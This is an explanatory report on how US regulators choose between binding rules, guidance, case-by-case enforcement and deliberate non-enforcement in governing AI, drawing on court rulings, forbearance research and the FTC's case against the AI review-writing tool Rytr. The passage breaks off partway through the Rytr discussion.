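# Enforcement discretion and formal rulemaking as tools for governing AI

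## The tools a regulator can choose from

Enforcement discretion is an agency's power to choose which violations of a law to pursue. In formal rulemaking, an agency makes a binding rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final text with reasons. Regulators use both to govern artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of that work falls to agencies that apply statutes older than the technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices business practices in general, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices lending and other consumer finance.

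Regulators' statutes leave a lot open. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, bans unfair or deceptive business practices but does not mention chatbots or credit models. The regulator has to decide what the ban requires of a particular product, and whether to act against a company that falls short. The choice of tool affects who has to obey, how soon, and how easily later officials can reverse course. It also affects who can sue, and US law treats lawsuits over an agency's actions very differently from lawsuits over its failure to act.

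### Binding rules

A binding rule has the force of a statute for everyone it covers. The default procedure for making one comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies act. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) lays out the steps.

The agency first drafts a proposal. If it counts as "significant", it goes to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks it against the president's policy and, for the costliest rules, reviews the agency's cost-benefit analysis. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, stating its legal authority and the rule's terms or subject. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the text. A significant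 rule goes back to the White House office before the agency publishes the final version, with a statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

On paper, that takes little more than two months. In practice, a contested rule rarely takes less than a year, and many take several. Congress also requires a slower procedure for some rules, including most FTC rules on unfair or deceptive practices. An agency can move faster if it has good cause to skip the proposal. *Federal Rulemaking*, a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covered 116 major "interim final" rules and 12 "direct final" rules that agencies issued without first proposing them between January 2013 and January 2025.

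US lawyers call notice-and-comment rulemaking "informal". They reserve "formal rulemaking" for rulemaking that includes a trial-like hearing at which interested parties present evidence. *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017) describes this procedure as "rarely used". In this report, "formal rulemaking" has its ordinary, wider meaning, which includes notice-and-comment rulemaking.

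A company can usually sue as soon as a rule is final. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that courts need not wait for someone to break a rule that makes firms comply with new restrictions or risk serious penalties, because such a rule harms them immediately. Judges can vacate (cancel) the rule if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required step or reasoned badly. Many of the grounds for a challenge come from the rulemaking procedure itself. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to answer a public comment adequately.

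Repealing a rule is also slow. An agency must generally repeat the procedure it used to make the rule (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025), and it must give reasons for the change. Congress can overturn a rule faster through a fast-track vote under the Congressional Review Act, which then bars the agency from reissuing one that is substantially the same.

### Guidance and policy statements

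Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires. A policy statement is guidance that announces how the agency intends to use its discretion, such as by not pursuing a certain kind of violation while companies adapt. Neither binds anyone, and the APA exempts both from notice and comment, so an agency can write one in weeks and withdraw it just as informally.

Firms often follow guidance even though it isn't binding, because it indicates whom the agency is likely to sue. But they have trouble challenging it in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts review only "final" action, meaning the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. Guidance often has no legal consequences, so a company that thinks the agency has misread the law may have to wait until the agency brings a case against it. If guidance works in practice as a binding rule,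 however, courts can review it and may strike it down because the agency skipped the comment stage.

### Cases, settlements and examinations

An agency can also accuse one company of breaking existing law, either in federal court or before its own tribunal. A case takes months to years, and the result binds only the defendant, though competitors read it closely. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) identifies two advantages of this approach for AI. An agency can subpoena training data and internal documents that companies treat as trade secrets, and, unlike a private plaintiff, it does not have to show that it was injured. The defendant can appeal, and since *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) it can take a claim that the agency's structure is unconstitutional directly to a federal court.

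Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding duties without a trial. The company gives up its right to appeal, and outsiders have almost no way to contest the terms. FTC orders typically last twenty years unless the Commission modifies them or sets them aside. They matter because a first violation of Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty, while breaching an order does.

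Supervision is a regulator's routine, ongoing and mostly confidential examination of firms, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. Bank regulators and the CFPB supervise firms, but the FTC does not. An examiner who objects to a bank's lending model can get the bank to change it without a public order. If the bank contests the finding, it usually does so inside the agency. The public sees little of this process and has no practical way to challenge it.

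A no-action letter is a written statement to one company that the agency or its staff does not intend to act against a described product or practice. It takes weeks or months to obtain, and the agency can withdraw it. The letter does not change the law, so anyone else who has a right to sue the company can still do so.

An agency can also say nothing, which takes no time and leaves no document. Sometimes this silence is forbearance, meaning deliberate, revocable leniency towards violations the agency could pursue. An agency without the staff to bring a case is not forbearing, though the two situations look much the same from outside. Scholars have studied why agencies hold back and what rules cost the people who must follow them.

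### Why courts leave inaction alone

The leading case on enforcement discretion is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas objected that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs for medical uses but not for executions. They asked the agency to require warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from the prisons and prosecute people who knowingly supplied or bought them for executions. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction and said it would decline to act even if it did, because it generally brought such cases only over a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. An appeals court ordered the agency to carry out its statutory function, but the Supreme Court reversed.

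The strongest reason in Justice Rehnquist's opinion is that an agency cannot pursue every violation, so it has to weigh its resources, its chances of winning and its wider policies, which judges are badly placed to second-guess. Rehnquist also compared a decision not to enforce to a prosecutor's choice not to indict, and pointed out that an agency that does act gives a court something definite to review. His weaker reason is that an agency that refuses to act does not use coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which is true for the company it leaves alone but does little for the people the statute was meant to protect.

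Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act, as it did in a labor statute under which the government "shall" sue if it finds probable cause of a violation in a union election. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency's general policy of non-enforcement is so extreme that it amounts to an abdication of its duties. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, added that it did not settle whether courts can review an agency's refusal to enforce its own valid regulation. Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals with deference, and thought the FDA's view that other problems were more pressing was enough to uphold its refusal here.

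The law scholar Daniel Deacon, in *Administrative Forbearance* (2016), doubts that these limits constrain agencies in any meaningful way. A plaintiff must also show a concrete personal injury that a court order would probably cure, which is hard when the complaint is that the government did not act against someone else. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, notes that the Supreme Court has called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" but has also suggested that agencies may not abdicate enforcement. *Heckler* did not involve a refusal to start a rulemaking, and the Court did review such a refusal in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), though it described that kind of review as very deferential.

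So an agency that wants to relax a requirement has a reason to do it quietly, by not enforcing it. Deacon reports that critics accused the George W. Bush administration of doing this with coal-fired power plants. After courts struck down rules that loosened the requirements, the administration allegedly achieved the same result by not enforcing the old ones.

### Choosing between a rule and a case

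An agency that does want to act can usually choose between writing a general rule and deciding individual cases. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the SEC was considering plans to reorganize the company. They had committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them profit. The managers argued that the SEC could only write a rule for the future. The Supreme Court disagreed. It preferred that agencies make new standards by rule "as much as possible", but it left the choice mainly to them, because a problem may be unforeseen, too varied for a general rule, or too new for the agency to turn its tentative judgment into a fixed rule.

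That last ground fits a new technology rather well. The drawback is retroactivity, since the first defendant learns the standard only by losing a case under it. The Court accepted this where letting the conduct pass would do more harm. Lawson and Postell (2024) think lawyers have read far too much into the decision, and argue for a strong presumption against agencies making law through individual cases. Theirs is a minority reading, and agencies still follow the usual one.

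### What changed in 2024

Three Supreme Court rulings from the summer of 2024 shifted the balance, and two of them made rules less secure.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges now decide the best reading themselves and give weight to the agency's view only as far as it persuades them, unless the statute leaves the choice to the agency. The same standard applies when an agency interprets a statute in an enforcement lawsuit. But an agency that loses a lawsuit loses only that case and perhaps a precedent, while a court that strikes down a rule can end the whole policy at once. Courts also require clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates a question of great economic and political significance.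 *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system of government approval for releasing AI models would need new legislation, and that even then rulemaking might be too slow for the pace of AI.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) concerns the deadline for challenging a rule, whereas *Loper Bright* concerns the grounds. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, joined a suit in 2021 against a 2011 rule that capped the fees merchants pay on debit-card transactions. It argued that the cap let banks charge too much. The general deadline for suing the government is six years, and lower courts had mostly counted from the date of the rule. The Supreme Court counted from the date of the plaintiff's injury, so a business that did not exist when an agency wrote a rule can still challenge it,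 unless a specific statute sets another deadline. An agency that issues a rule can be sued by the people the rule is meant to help as well as by those it restricts, while an agency that issues no rule is mostly safe from suits by either group.

The third ruling, the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), makes enforcement cases harder to bring. The SEC had tried an investment adviser before its own tribunal, which has no jury, and imposed a $300,000 penalty for fraud. The Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so the SEC must bring those cases in federal court. The law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Bars SEC Administrative Proceedings for Civil Penalties* notes that the decision may not apply to other remedies, such as orders to stop a practice or hand back profits. The ruling affects the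 FTC less because it already had to go to court for civil penalties.

### Leaving a law unenforced and switching it off

When an agency declines to enforce a law, the law still applies. Congress sometimes grants an agency a stronger power, which Deacon calls "administrative forbearance authority," to remove the legal force of a statutory requirement for everyone or for a whole class of firms. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission classed broadband providers as common carriers, which automatically subjected them to a long list of duties, and used a power of this kind to lift many of those duties.

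This kind of forbearance is harder to revoke than ordinary leniency. In all of Deacon's examples the agency used notice and comment, and courts can review the result like any other rule. The forbearance also tends to outlast a change of administration, and it stops private parties from suing over the cancelled duty. Some scholars think such powers are unconstitutional because they let an agency undo what Congress enacted. These scholars cite *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), which struck down the president's power to cancel individual spending items. Deacon answers that the agency is carrying out the statute, since Congress wrote the power to cancel the duty into it.

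A company that relies only on leniency has none of this protection. It may still be breaking the law, and the agency's next leaders can bring a case over the same conduct before the time limit for suing runs out.

### The tools side by side

The times below are typical ones, not legal limits.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Time to make | How it ends | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Everyone it covers | A year or more | New rulemaking, act of Congress, or a court vacates it | Anyone it injures, usually at once |
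| Guidance | No one | Weeks to months | Agency withdraws it | Often no one until the agency brings a case |
| Policy statement | No one | Weeks to months | Agency withdraws it | Rarely anyone |
| Individual case | The defendant | Months to years | Final judgment or settlement | The defendant |
| Consent order | The company that signs | Months, after an investigation | It expires, or the agency sets it aside | Almost no one |
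| Supervision | The examined firm, in practice | Continuous | Examiners drop the matter | The firm, mostly inside the agency |
| No-action letter | No one | Weeks to months | It expires, or the agency withdraws it | Rarely anyone |
| Silence | No one | None | Agency acts | Presumptively no one |

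## What research says about leaving laws unenforced and about the cost of rules

Alisha Holland, a political scientist who studies Latin American cities, found politicians who could have removed unlicensed street vendors and squatters but chose not to. Scholars of poorer countries had usually attributed unenforced laws to too few inspectors or corrupt ones.

### Unable or unwilling

The idea of forbearance as deliberate, revocable leniency comes from *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015). The definition excludes governments too weak to punish violators. It also excludes governments that pardon violators or change the law, because they have given up the right to punish them. President Obama's 2012 decision not to deport undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children fits the definition because the authorities had the budget and agents to deport them, the president chose not to, and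 a successor could reverse the order.

Holland (2016) admits in *Forbearance* that capacity complicates the definition of forbearance, because a government can underfund an agency so that it won't enforce the law. She offers ways to tell a lack of capacity from a choice not to enforce. One clue is where enforcement stops. If inspectors and police do their work and a politician then halts the sanction, capacity isn't the obstacle.

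To find out why politicians would do this, Holland surveyed 900 voters in Bogotá. Most wanted the laws kept but opposed enforcing them. Only 30% approved of unlicensed vending and 13% of squatting, yet 86% opposed confiscating the vendors' goods and 63% opposed evicting the squatters. In an experiment within the survey, each respondent heard short, randomly assigned descriptions of imaginary candidates for mayor. When a candidate would clear the streets of vendors, 78% thought the candidate unlikely to favor the poor, compared with 33% when the candidate would leave the vendors alone. The type of jobs promise made little difference, as 57% thought a candidate who offered public employment programs was unlikely to favor the poor and 59% thought the same of one who offered to help business.

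In Bogotá, voters took a promise not to enforce the law as a more credible sign of sympathy than a promise to spend. Reactions to imaginary candidates are weak evidence about real votes, but Holland also reviewed more than 300 local campaign platforms in Lima and found promises of leniency throughout the poor districts.

Leniency can also favor the rich. Holland calls it progressive when poorer people gain more from it, in money or relative to their income, and regressive when richer people do. If a city ignores all electricity theft, factories gain the most money, while poor households may gain more relative to their income. If it prosecutes factories but ignores theft in poor neighborhoods, the policy is clearly progressive. The public seems to notice the difference, since only 2% of the Bogotá respondents approved of industrial electricity theft or tax loopholes. Leniency towards a company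 that sells AI products looks more like leniency towards factories, although the company's customers may share the gain through lower prices.

Leaving laws unenforced has drawbacks even for the poor. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Holland pointed out that politicians can change their minds about tolerating vendors and squatters, and that illegal markets attract slum landlords and mafia bosses. Vendors and squatters also receive leniency as a favor, when they might otherwise have had a right.

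A regulator can trade leniency for things other than votes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only EU body that can start infringement cases against member states that break EU law. It opened 1,952 cases in 2004 and 643 in 2018, a fall of 67%, even though the EU had gained members. The number it referred to the EU Court of Justice fell by 87%. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, drew on two dozen interviews with EU officials and concluded that the Commission's leaders feared enforcement would lose them governments' support for new legislation. The Commission attributed part of the fall to a procedure for settling complaints through dialogue before a case begins. Kelemen and Pavone found that political leaders had imposed that procedure despite overwhelming opposition from the Commission's civil servants.

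They reject the explanation that governments had become more law-abiding, though breaches that nobody pursues are hard to count. If they are right, the Commission enforced existing law less strictly so that it could keep making new law, which means writing rules and enforcing them can compete for the same political goodwill.

### Leniency as a hidden subsidy

Governments also use leniency to help an industry. Dewey and Di Carlo, in *Governing through non-enforcement* (2021), describe this in the tax systems of Germany and Italy. When a tax office audits only some firms, the others can evade tax and either keep the money as profit or cut their prices to take customers from competitors that pay. This works much like a subsidy, and it helps governments get around EU rules that restrict state aid to companies.

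Tax offices in rich democracies have some independence from ministers, so governments that weaken tax enforcement do so indirectly. They write unclear laws or weak penalties, or repeal measures that were working ("legal sabotage"), keep the enforcement agency short of staff ("organizational sabotage"), or leave a known gap in the law open year after year ("shirking").

In Germany, the federal government sets the main taxes and the states collect them, but revenue sharing among the states takes back most of what a poorer state gains by collecting more. By one calculation, Schleswig-Holstein kept about €9 of each extra €100 of wage tax. Rich states also lose revenue under this system, and Dewey and Di Carlo think they audit lightly to attract business. Bavaria had about 1,790 tax auditors in 2011, when official staffing calculations called for 2,200. In 2010, a small Bavarian firm could expect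 an audit about once every 37 years, instead of the recommended 14 to 20.

Dewey and Di Carlo have no order from a Bavarian minister to be lenient with local firms, and they acknowledge that intent is hard to prove. A tax office could also be understaffed because the state wanted to save money. They infer intent from the context. Bavaria's own audit office had warned about the shortage since 1998, the shortage was worst in the rich states, and Bavaria refused to take part in talks about reform.

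In Italy, lax tax enforcement benefited small firms and the self-employed, especially in the poorer South. A reform in the early 1970s raised the number of potential income-tax payers from 4.8 million to 22.75 million without a matching increase in staff, and in 1981 inspectors checked only 1.5% of eligible taxpayers. Italy has also had more than 80 tax amnesties in its history. After decades of lenient enforcement, many businesses could survive only by underpaying, so collecting taxes in full would destroy jobs in places with few others. The government could always legally revoke this leniency, as Holland's definition requires, but doing so had become very hard politically.

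The Bavarian audits can also illustrate the standard economic model of deterrence. In that model, a firm complies when the chance of detection (*p*) times the penalty (*F*) exceeds the cost of complying (*C*):

*p* × *F* > *C*

In a hypothetical example, a firm would save €10,000 a year by evading tax but lose €320,000 if an audit exposed it. It would break even at a 3.1% annual chance of an audit, or one every 32 years. Bavaria's actual average interval between audits of small firms was 29.9 years in 2009. At that rate the expected penalty would be about €10,700 a year, so the firm would pay its tax. In 2010 the interval grew to 37.1 years, which would cut the expected penalty to about €8,600, and the firm would cheat even under the same tax law. With an audit every 20 years, the expected penalty would be €16,000 a year.

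The model assumes that an audit always finds the evasion, that the firm knows the odds and that it cares only about money. Even so, it shows a weakness of general consumer law. A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty, so a first offender risks only legal bills, bad publicity and the burden of a long-lasting order. A binding rule can attach a penalty to the first violation, and more investigators can raise the chance of detection, but an agency that can neither issue such a rule nor add investigators has little means of deterring firms.

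### Leniency towards failing banks

One of the costliest known cases of regulatory leniency involved American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. By the early 1980s, high interest rates had made many of them insolvent, because they had to pay depositors more than their old fixed-rate loans earned. Closing all the insolvent ones would have exhausted the fund that insured their deposits. Regulators instead reduced the capital that associations had to hold and let many insolvent ones stay open.

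The owners then had a strong incentive to gamble. They had little of their own money left to lose, and they would keep any gains while the insurance fund took the losses. Insured depositors kept supplying money however risky the lending became. Some associations recovered when interest rates fell, which is the usual argument for patience. In 1991, however, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that delay in closing insolvent institutions had added about $66 billion to the cost, roughly doubling it. Economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

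The estimate of what delay cost depends on a comparison with prompt closure, and regulators in the early 1980s did not have the money to close every insolvent institution promptly. But it is well understood that delay does a lot of damage when a firm can keep adding to harm that others bear. People who rely on a company's AI system can be exposed in the same way as depositors, but without deposit insurance.

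### Priorities, permissions and promises

How far an agency may go in leaving a law alone is also a constitutional question. The law professor Zachary Price gives the most developed answer in *The Enforcement Mess* (2020). He accepts that US officials may drop a case for reasons specific to it, and may pursue one kind of violation before another when they lack time for both. In his view, they may not license violations in advance or exempt whole categories of people from a statute. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In 1689 Parliament rejected the power to suspend statutes that English kings had claimed, and Price argues that the framers meant to rule it out as well.

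Price concedes that the difference between setting priorities and changing the law is often one of mindset and degree. Courts mostly stay out of non-enforcement, and they lack workable standards for judging an agency's priorities. But when officials announce a definite permission, courts can usefully set it aside, which may restore the law's power to deter.

Price's account also bears on published thresholds, which look attractive for governing AI. The Food and Drug Administration issued "action levels" for unavoidable contaminants in food, such as aflatoxins, and described them as a statement of its enforcement plans. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the levels functioned as a rule about which food was unlawful, and that the agency needed notice and comment to adopt them. A regulator that announced an acceptable error rate for credit models could face the same objection.

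Price argues that promises of non-enforcement must generally stay revocable. If people could use a promise they relied on as a defense, officials could cancel any law they disliked by encouraging people to break it. Courts mostly agree. They sometimes protect defendants whom officials had told that their conduct was legal, but generally not those whom officials had only promised not to prosecute.

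Allowing the government to enforce a law after promising not to is hard on people who relied on the promise. Price's *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017) gives this rule what it calls "an uneasy defense". Its main examples are the federal policies that left state-licensed marijuana businesses alone and deferred the deportation of some immigrants. Neither policy guaranteed anything in writing, yet both led large numbers of people without legal training to take serious risks. Immigrants who applied for deferral gave the government their names and addresses. As exceptions for such cases, Price would bar the government from using information that people handed over in reliance on a promise, and would recognize a defense where officials have openly ignored a law for a very long time.

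In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending the program for immigrants who had arrived as children, because the administration had not properly considered how they had come to depend on it. Price calls the opinion confused and expects it to have little effect on other cases. If courts applied it widely, an administration could protect its leniency from its successors by getting people to rely on it. That would make some favored groups safer, but it would also make non-enforcement a good way to undo a statute.

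### Waiting for better information

A regulator may hold back on a new technology because it knows too little to write a good rule. In *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* (2025), sent to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics, a nonprofit research group, recommends a policy of "strategic forbearance". Agencies would keep enforcing general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, but would put off AI-specific rules while they gathered evidence. Holland uses "forbearance" in a different sense.

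The argument for waiting to write rules uses the economic idea of option value. Firms build systems and hire people to comply with a rule, and those costs are hard to recover. A regulator that waits can write the rule later with better information, a choice it gives up by acting now. Early rules are also likely to ban some harmless uses and overlook some harmful ones.

The center's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to inform passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. The agency kept its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground. The center credits this policy with a thriving industry and says the FAA now has enough flight data to write good standards.

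The Federal Aviation Administration may have the data it needs to write safety standards for commercial spaceflight passengers, but it is still banned from doing so. The ban was originally due to end in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028, when it will have lasted more than 23 years. In 2023, major industry groups argued for more time. It is also unclear how much of the industry's success the ban explains, since the center's list includes reusable rockets, which earn money without carrying passengers. Spaceflight passengers also sign a consent form, unlike people whom an algorithm turns down for a loan.

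Evidence on leniency gives some support to critics who argue that waiting lets harmful practices become entrenched. Italian firms came to depend on the money they kept by not paying tax. Holland told Princeton Alumni Weekly that informal building accounts for a quarter to a half of urban development in many Latin American cities, and a city can stop the first shack more easily than it can clear a neighborhood. By the time a regulator can show that an AI product does harm, its makers may have customers, investors and lobbyists who depend on it.

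Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early rules on technology also lock in early designs, and that large companies shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. Dickinson would rely on the courts and the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Supporters and critics of early rules therefore both worry about decisions that nobody can undo. Waiting makes more sense when the harm is small or repairable, when the agency is actually collecting information, and when it will still have the power to act afterwards. Spaceflight met the first two conditions fairly well but not the third.

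The center also recommends more waivers and pilot programs, so that companies can deploy AI under rules written for humans. These can also be slow. In the center's own example, General Motors asked in January 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car. The US road-safety regulator took 15 months to invite public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020, before the regulator had made a decision.

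### Do procedures make rules too slow?

Many US law professors believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies can't issue needed rules in reasonable time. Donald Elliott coined the term at a Duke Law School conference in 1990, and Thomas McGarity made it famous in a 1992 article. If they are right, agencies should be writing fewer rules, taking longer over them and turning to guidance instead.

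The claim that procedural requirements have ossified rulemaking had little systematic testing until Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. Government databases started only in 1983, too late to show what rulemaking was like before it supposedly ossified. Yackee and Yackee compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, looking at the number of rules, the share of proposals that became final, the time these took and the use of less formal documents. They found the evidence for ossification mixed and relatively weak. In the supposedly ossified years, agencies still issued historically large numbers of rules, and did so fairly quickly.

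Yackee and Yackee's earlier paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered more agencies, using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Its results "largely disconfirm" the thesis that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. There were also signs that these requirements speed rules up, although this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites two other studies with similar findings. In an analysis of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, White House review had barely any association with how long a rule took. In a study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back, judicial review "did not significantly impede" the agencies' goals.

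Richard Pierce, a leading proponent of the ossification thesis, was unpersuaded. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he proposes judging delay by the opinion of people who know an agency's work, and says a "veritable army" of them regard ossification as the source of serious problems. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a count of rules, since experts may remember only the painful ones. But counts can also mislead, because agencies issue many routine rules, and the average delay can be short even if the few costly, contested rules take years. Counts of published rules also omit any that agencies were deterred from proposing.

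The Yackees' findings are only modestly reassuring for an AI regulator, because the AI rules that matter are the contested ones. But the findings do weaken the claim that procedural requirements generally keep agencies from making rules. Dickinson relies on that claim in arguing that agencies now avoid rules and govern through guidance and informal enforcement, which are less open and less accountable to the public.

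### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

If agencies turn to guidance, its effect depends largely on whether firms follow it. Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), including current and former officials, industry lawyers and executives, and nonprofit staff. Critics had long complained that agencies use guidance to impose rules without going through the public rulemaking procedure. In a summary for the law blog Notice & Comment, Parrillo reports that these complaints are often well founded.

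The pressure to follow an agency's optional guidance comes largely from firms' circumstances. Some firms need the agency's approval before they can sell a product, and they won't risk a dispute while they wait for it. Others deal with the same examiners year after year and want their goodwill. Large firms employ compliance officers, who tend to favor following the agency's advice. And few firms want to challenge the agency's reading of the law in court when losing could bring a ruinous penalty.

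Many firms also like guidance. They want clarity above all, according to *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance* (Rubin 2022), a review of Parrillo's study. One interviewee said, "Tell [me] what I can do and what I can't do," and the firm would build its business around the answer.

The interviews help explain why firms sometimes comply more than a simple calculation of penalties predicts. They can't show how often firms comply, and people who agree to talk about guidance may have stronger feelings about it than most. The interviews also suggest that a bank with examiners in the building will probably follow guidance on AI. A start-up that sells a chatbot has much less reason to, because it needs no license, meets no examiner and may have no compliance officer.

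### A rule and discretion over eight years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency wants firms to stop a harmful practice and looks eight years ahead. A rule takes three years to make, which leaves five for it to operate. It has a 60% chance of surviving in court, and if it survives, 80% of firms comply. The expected result is 5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4 years of full compliance, counting two years in which half the firms comply as one full year.

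The alternative is to bring cases under existing law, which starts at once but persuades only 30% of firms. There is a 50% chance that new leaders abandon the effort after year four. The first four years yield 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the last four yield 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, for a total of 1.8, which is less than the rule yields. If the rule's chance of surviving in court falls to 40%, however, it yields only 5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6. The two options yield the same amount when that chance is 45%.

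The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumptions | Rule | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Rule has a 40% chance in court | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Rule takes one year | 3.36 | 1.80 |
| Rule takes five years | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Agency looks only five years ahead | 0.96 | 1.35 |

With the original 60% chance in court, the rule comes out ahead as long as it takes less than about four and a quarter years. The argument over ossification therefore matters in practice, because the rule comes out well ahead at the speed the Yackees found for ordinary rules but may not at the speed Pierce fears. The last row is especially relevant to AI. A slow rule never makes up for its delay if the product or practice will have changed beyond recognition in five years.

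An agency can also do both. If it has enough staff to bring cases during the three years it spends writing the rule, it gains another 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 years, for a total of 3.3. This arithmetic doesn't account for the quality of the rule. Eighty percent compliance with a badly aimed rule could be worse than 30% compliance with a sensible general law.

### Questions to put to each case

The research suggests six questions to ask when a regulator chooses between a rule and its own discretion.

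- Does existing law clearly cover the conduct? A ban on lying about a product needs little interpretation. Where the duty itself is in doubt, the first defendant pays for the uncertainty, and other firms can argue that their own case is different.
- Can anyone see the violations? A street vendor stands in plain view, but a rejected borrower can't see how a model treated other applicants. Hidden harms call for records, audits or examinations, and an agency may need a rule to demand them.
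- Is the threat credible? That depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and also on whether the firm needs the agency's goodwill.
- Will the policy last through lawsuits and a change of administration? Leniency can itself become hard to end once enough people depend on it.
- Who else can enforce the law? States and private plaintiffs may carry on when a national agency stops, though they don't always fill the gap. In the EU, Kelemen and Pavone found, private lawsuits and Commission cases had historically risen together.
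- Who bears the harm if the regulator waits? Investors who can read a risk disclosure are better placed to wait than children, or borrowers who never learn that a model misjudged them.

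## Fake reviews: the FTC's case against Rytr and its rule on reviews

A business that posts fake reviews breaks Section 5 because it deceives shoppers about who is recommending its product. But fake reviews can be profitable. Consumer Reports (2024), the American nonprofit that tests products, cited research linking favorable Yelp reviews to a 5% to 9% rise in restaurant revenue. It also cited two estimates that put the fake share of online reviews at 30% and 39%, though nobody can count them precisely because convincing fakes look real.

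In August 2024 the FTC published a rule covering businesses that write, buy or sell fake reviews. In September it announced a case against Rytr, a company whose AI software wrote reviews for its subscribers. At the end of 2025 the rule was still in force, but the FTC had set aside its order against Rytr.

### A tool for writing reviews

The FTC brought the Rytr case as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases announced on September 25, 2024. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the cases made clear that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The FTC accused four of the defendants of making false promises about their own AI products, and Rytr of supplying a tool that others could use to deceive people.

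Rytr sold a writing assistant that drafted text for 43 purposes, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021 the options included "Testimonial & Review". Users picked a tone and typed a few words, and subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate as much as they liked. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The software returned a review in the voice of a happy dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, though the user had supplied none of those details.

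The FTC found in Rytr's records that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced more than 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone. A subscriber who signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

The majority brought two charges, one of which was that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Under this doctrine, a company can violate Section 5 by giving someone else the materials for a deception, even if it never deals with the public. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court decision against a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods, which misled shoppers even though the shops knew the truth.

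The other charge was unfairness. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The majority argued that fake reviews lead shoppers to waste money and cost honest sellers business, and that shoppers cannot tell a convincing fake from a real review. It saw no benefit to weigh against this harm because it thought the feature had practically no legitimate use.

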